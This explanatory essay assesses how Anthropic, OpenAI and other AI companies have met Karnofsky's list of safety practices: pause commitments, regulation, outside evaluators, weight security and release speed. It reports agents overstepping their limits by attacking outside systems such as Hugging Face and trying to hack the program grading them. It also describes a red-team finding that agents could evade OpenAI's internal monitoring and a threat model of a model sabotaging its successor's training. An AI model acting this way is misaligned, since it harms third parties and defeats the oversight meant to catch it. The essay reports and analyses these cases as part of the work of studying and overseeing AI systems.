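In place of the pause, Anthropic promised to publish two kinds of document. The first is a Risk Report, published every three to six months, which covers its public models and any internal ones that could pose significant extra risk. In it, Anthropic explains why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. If that argument relies partly on how little Anthropic adds to the risk from other companies, the report must be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in choosing the board. The second is a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that Anthropic will grade itself on but does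 not treat as hard commitments. One goal is to keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, including from the company's own staff and models.

Karnofsky's main objection to the old policy was that some of its targets were impossible. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the next thresholds within two years, and the company would then need to protect its weights from state-backed hackers. He saw no way to do that in time without something like a pause, perhaps of several years. The ASL-3 work had gone well because the jailbreak target was hard but achievable, but nobody could turn the next targets into a useful plan. He compares this to running a 5K, where aiming for a personal record produces a faster time than aiming for a world record.

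He also thought the policy was distorting the company's judgement. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed a line, it would have to stop or slow down at great cost, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. He does not think the company made unreasonable decisions, but he says he felt the pressure. In a Risk Report, Anthropic can admit that a risk is high without triggering a pause, which makes honesty easier but also means the admission need not change anything.

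His remaining reason was that rivals would not follow. The emphasis had changed markedly since his minefield essay of December 2022, where he imagined two companies that would each love to go slowly but feared the other would not. Such companies would rather go slowly together than race, but would rather race than go slowly alone. A promise from each to slow down if the other does would solve their problem.

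If one company would rather race whatever the other does, a conditional promise from its rival never takes effect, and an unconditional one gives the racing company the lead. Karnofsky had already argued in the 2025 interview that the industry is like this. He now adds that some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity, but he declines to name them.

The 2022 story was only one of the dangers Karnofsky described, and he had always assumed that some developers would be incautious. But the more incautious companies there are, the less a careful company can achieve by making a promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) still has an appendix of commitments that apply when Anthropic can be confident that its competitors are taking similar precautions. Karnofsky expects these commitments to have little effect, good or bad, because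 companies know too little about one another's safeguards.

One commenter compared Anthropic dropping its promise to pause to abandoning nuclear deterrence. Retaliation does no good after a first strike, but a believable threat to retaliate may prevent the strike. The commenter argued that Anthropic should likewise have judged its promise by whether it discouraged a race, not by whether pausing looked sensible in the middle of one. This is a good objection if rivals dislike racing, but a threat to pause would not deter rivals who would welcome Anthropic's absence. The disagreement is therefore about what other companies want, and neither side offered much evidence about that.

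### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Karnofsky's critics were angrier about the earlier promise than about the new policy. One wrote that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the RSP tied the company to the mast, like Odysseus among the Sirens. In 2023 Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had told a sceptic that the policy set clear conditions for pausing. He now replied that he had been explaining what the policy contained, not whether it might change. The critic compared this to a website owner who assures a worried user that the privacy policy forbids sharing private messages, then changes the policy, as one of its clauses allows, and shares them.

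Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the RSP and had said it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments. He accepted that the company was responsible for giving the impression of a firmer commitment. He had expected a new kind of policy to change a great deal, and would have proposed a far less ambitious one if he had known that people would treat any loosening as dishonourable. Even the critic who made the mast complaint said that Karnofsky himself had been consistent.

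Karnofsky is right that the text contained an exception, but it was in a footnote. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by calling the RSP "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards, so people who took that sentence at face value were not careless. Anthropic issued that version in May, three months after Karnofsky had begun pressing for the change.

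Some people say they acted on the promise to pause. One commenter wrote that people had made career decisions because of it. Another had met people who wanted the United States to beat China to powerful AI, and who assumed that Anthropic's model weights would be safe from Chinese theft because the company had committed to protecting them. Karnofsky guessed that there was at least some truth in complaints that people had relied on such commitments, but said he had seen few specifics about who had made them or who had planned around them. It is fair to ask for specifics, but the employees' assurances were mostly private, so outsiders would struggle to document them.

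Another commenter was astonished that such a long discussion had ignored money. The commenter wrote that a stock market listing would make Dario Amodei a billionaire, and Karnofsky too through his marriage. Karnofsky answered many other objections in the thread, but apparently not this one.

By Karnofsky's own account, the cost of a pause could put heavy pressure on Anthropic's judgement under the old policy. The profits from a new model can do the same, and version 3.0 does nothing to reduce them, so concerns about money are harder to dismiss. A critic argued along these lines that Anthropic could not be trusted to govern itself. Karnofsky replied that he had meant the psychological pressure that makes people reluctant to admit mistakes, not pressure from executives, but a biased risk assessment is just as dangerous if the bias is unconscious.

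Outside review would help more. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy required it only for extremely capable models and, as Williams and Freund read it, only if the company had also significantly redacted the report. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust power to request reviews and approve the reviewers. The company has kept revising the policy and reached version 3.4 in July.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it as better than keeping a promise to pause that Anthropic would not carry out. They had already doubted that it would ever pause. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. They also argue that if Anthropic blames a collective problem for dropping the promise, it should push harder for regulation that binds everyone.

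### From promises to laws

Karnofsky's prediction that companies would copy one another has largely come true, although they copied the idea of having a policy more closely than the details. Governments followed with California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, which all require leading developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic credits the principles behind the companies' policies with helping to shape these rules. In 2024 Karnofsky guessed that practices might be ready for regulation in about two years, which was roughly right.

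The resulting laws require much less than Karnofsky had hoped. SB 53 makes companies follow their own safety frameworks but lets them decide what those frameworks say. Karnofsky says lawmakers have not come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or pauses. He has noticed that they are much more willing to require what companies already do, especially if it does not slow the companies down. If that pattern holds, commitments that would slow companies down will remain voluntary.

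The EU comes closest to an exception. A commenter pointed out to Karnofsky that under its code of practice, companies should go ahead with a model only if they judge the risks acceptable, which sounds a lot like a duty to pause. The company makes that judgement first, but regulators can now challenge it. As The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026), the European Commission has been able to evaluate models and restrict their sale since 2 August. It can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

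The US federal government moved more slowly. When Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it wrote that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that safety discussions had not yet gained meaningful traction at the federal level. Where only a voluntary commitment applies, a company can abandon it without breaking the law.

There is still no treaty, which is the last step in Karnofsky's sequence and the most important one by his argument for version 3.0. He dropped the pause because some rivals would keep racing anyway, and a rule in one country cannot stop a rival in another.

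## Have companies done the rest of what the list asks?

Outsiders can check some of Karnofsky's other items from public documents, and two groups of researchers have done this for many companies. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split eight promises that companies made to the US government from 2023 onwards into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They scored 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two people separately scored each company on each indicator and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). The average was 53.3%, and Apple scored lowest with 13.3%.

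Karnofsky's commercial-motive test asks whether a company's wish to sell products would also explain a decision. Scores tend to be highest on the items where it would. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, which also advertises the models. Only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering their trust and safety teams. A zero means only that the researchers did not find enough public evidence, so a secretive company can score badly while behaving well.

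The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) is more recent and relies more on judgement. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence up to 3 June and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators within a domain, and the institute averaged the grades. The table leaves out the domain on current harms, which Karnofsky ranked lower.

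| | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F | F | D |
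| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The "existential safety" column comes closest to the first item on Karnofsky's list. It covers technical safety research, support for outside researchers, internal monitoring and the company's plan for keeping control of very capable AI. No company scored above a D+. The institute campaigns on AI risk and published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so readers who are less worried about that risk may find the grades harsh. The ranking is harder to dismiss, since the same panel judged every company.

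### Research and outside scrutiny

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to give a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new "superalignment" team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Fortune reported that month that the team had never received the promised share. Customers would not have noticed whether OpenAI kept the promise, so keeping it would have been good evidence of a motive other than profit. Outsiders also could not check whether OpenAI was keeping it while the team existed.

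Karnofsky wanted companies to work with outside safety researchers, and until recently that often meant letting them test a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests come too late, because a misaligned model could do harm inside the company long before the public sees it. In the summer of 2026, for example, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI platform Hugging Face's, and tried to hack the program grading their work. According to Apollo, the problem arose much too early in development for a test of the final model to catch it.

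In September Anthropic promised to bring in embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with lasting access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a six-member team from METR had started work. Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

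Anthropic has also hired the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) put each company's expected investment at $1 billion or more over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic is paying the firm that will evaluate it, and that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better.

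OpenAI's version, which began in November with four organisations, is narrower:

- Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months. They are examining whether models try to subvert human control and whether OpenAI would detect it.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward.
- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests.
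- Goodfire is studying the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces some of Apollo's terms. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. In MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short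 of what Altman promised. He is right, since the assessors cannot read internal messages that an employee normally could.

Outside reviewers have found problems even with limited access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, before METR had its new access. Their best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Anthropic could have vetoed the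 review but made no redactions.

Two outside researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks trying to evade the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reported several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and found that OpenAI was not monitoring any reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI has since begun monitoring every such run for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

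Redactions are a bigger problem when the evidence is commercially valuable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Karnofsky might accept that reason, but readers have to trust METR's judgement.

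Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that such trust is enough. She argues that talk of "auditing" is premature because no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Unlike an accountant, who can check a company's books against known rules, an AI evaluator is still working out what the rules should be. Researchers elsewhere need to see the evidence to help with that work.

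Commercial motives explain some of this openness. Customers and governments were alarmed after the Hugging Face attack, so outside approval is worth paying for. But commercial motives explain much less well why a company would let outsiders publish a finding that its safety case is inadequate.

### Security

Karnofsky asked for security beyond what business requires. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo and colleagues for RAND, a US research organisation, describes what that might involve. It sets out five levels of protection, the highest of which would withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. That level calls for measures such as completely isolated networks, physical limits on how fast data can leave them, and new hardware that lets people use a model without exposing its weights. Nevo and colleagues did not think any company could reach this level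 quickly or without help from the national security community.

Public evidence suggests that companies are far from providing the security the list asks for. Wang and colleagues gave 11 of their 16 companies zero for protecting weights, and the best three, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, each met two of three indicators. Only Anthropic mentioned a programme against insider threats. The average was 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but 11 zeros and a top score of 66.7% make that impossible.) The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the newer index, says companies disclose too little about weight security for it to judge. The clearest evidence available is therefore Anthropic's decision to turn protection against states into a recommendation for the whole industry, which suggests a move away from what the list asks. As Karnofsky had warned, profit gives companies little reason to pay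 for that level of protection.

By 2026 Karnofsky had doubts about prioritizing the security of model weights. Security specialists distinguish confidentiality (keeping secrets in) from integrity (keeping anyone from tampering with a system), and his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours touched on the difference. Neither a person who secretly trained a model to serve their own ends nor a misaligned model that sabotaged its successor's training would need to steal the weights. Securing the weights does little against either threat, but good records of who changed what, and checks on those records, might catch both.

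Another reason for doubt is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. This requires access to the stronger model's outputs, not its weights. The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026) that three US security agencies had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026), quoted an American official as saying that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

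Distillation weakens the minefield argument for guarding weights, because an incautious developer can get some of a careful company's progress by training on its model's answers. The argument still has some force, since a thief who has the weights gets all of the model's abilities at once and can strip out its safeguards, while a distilled copy takes more work and usually falls short of the original. But a company that sells everyone access to its best model will have trouble keeping that model's abilities to itself, however well it protects the weights.

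### Speed

Anthropic has not followed the rule in Karnofsky's playbook against releasing anything more advanced than its rivals have. He thought a company could follow this rule and still make large profits. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* put the previous record, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at 169. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point increase equals a little over four months of progress at that rate.

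Following the rule in this case might have required Anthropic to wait only about a week, since Epoch reported on 17 November that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Fable 5.2. Google's experience also suggests that a company can compete without having the leading model. On 18 November it released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks. Artificial Analysis, in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026), ranked the model third overall but found that it matched Fable 5.2 as a coding agent at about half the cost per task.

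This somewhat supports Karnofsky's claim about profits, though Google, unlike Anthropic, also earns money from search. It isn't evidence of restraint, because releasing four models in seven weeks pushes rivals to hurry even if none of the four is the best in the world. If all the leading companies followed the rule, none could release a better model than those already available. Karnofsky might welcome that, but the companies' investors would not.

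Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a "race to the top" on safety works better when Anthropic is in the lead. He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices made them choose it, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that leading also accelerates the field, but still thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable. He wants laws that limit how fast companies can advance and prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

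Amodei also described voluntary steps by Anthropic, including a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research. Critics call this far too little, and a rough calculation supports them. Suppose a new model doubles the speed of research and its successor arrives after 90 days. With no wait, the company does as much research in that time as it would in 180 days at the old speed. With the wait, it works for 14 days at the old speed and 76 at double speed, which is equivalent to 166 days at the old speed, or only about 8% less. The wait could still help catch an obviously dangerous model before the company uses it to build the next one.

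A doubling of research speed is a realistic assumption. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was not yet making its research twice as fast. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the company was less sure in the private version of the same document, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

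The best evidence of costly restraint concerns particular models and customers. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) records an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. Amodei listed things that had cost Anthropic money in the past year, including filtering biology questions aggressively, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and delaying Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. Calvin had listed deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

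Both lists are fair. Anthropic gave up revenue by delaying Mythos, and it earns some credit for that under the commercial-motive test. But releasing a powerful hacking tool would have brought lawsuits, and announcing its abilities was excellent publicity. Amodei was right to call the computing deals ordinary business, but Karnofsky wanted careful companies to avoid speeding up the field where they could, and ordinary business of this kind speeds it up.

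### Control, staff and investors

OpenAI's nonprofit board, Karnofsky's example of unusual governance, dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor. Many of them stood to gain from a pending share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

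The board never said it was stopping a dangerous model, and it explained itself badly, so this was not a clean test of whether such a structure can put safety first. But it did show that legal control is of little use if staff and investors can leave and take the company with them. Karnofsky had listed employee and investor expectations as a separate item, but a board that neglects them may be unable to use its formal powers at all.

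In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, in which the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% and Microsoft about 27%. The foundation kept the right to appoint the directors, and its safety committee can block a release. These powers preserve more public-interest control than its stake alone would. But the Future of Life Institute's reviewers want OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the company's internal Safety Advisory Group.

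Anthropic was a public benefit corporation from early on, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares in the company, has the power to choose a majority of its board. In 2023 Anthropic disclosed that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, so it matters a great deal who the shareholders are. In October 2026 Anthropic filed the document that US companies need to sell shares to the public. Once anyone can buy its shares, it can no longer pick its investors in the way Karnofsky advised. It can warn them, and the law requires it to set out the main risks, but a warning will not make investors such as pension funds happy if the company shelves a profitable model.

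OpenAI's treatment of departing staff was nearly the opposite of what Karnofsky advised. Vox revealed in May 2024 that departing employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to criticise the company. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former employees from the agreements. Karnofsky did want companies to prevent leaks of dangerous information, but a ban on criticism protects a company's reputation and silences the people best placed to notice a broken safety promise.

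Companies have improved since then, but unevenly. Only Anthropic and OpenAI, of the nine companies in the index, had published whistleblowing policies by mid-2026. The institute's reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, and found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies.

### When OpenAI stopped training

Karnofsky wanted companies to discuss in advance when they would stop training more powerful models. OpenAI faced this question twice in late summer 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026). Cotra links OpenAI's slowdown and a similar one at Anthropic to that summer's incidents with misaligned agents.

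OpenAI's next pause was broader. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had since cut frontier training off from the live internet and built a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

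A purely commercial company might have done the same, because agents that break into other firms' computers invite lawsuits and regulation, and 11 days is a short delay. But OpenAI stopped its most valuable work without waiting for its competitors to stop too, which companies had been reluctant to promise. The Future of Life Institute notes that in June, both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the option of a pause only if well-resourced rivals in several countries stopped at the same time. OpenAI paused in response to visible failures that it could plausibly fix, while Karnofsky's harder case is a model that seems to behave well but that nobody can show is safe.
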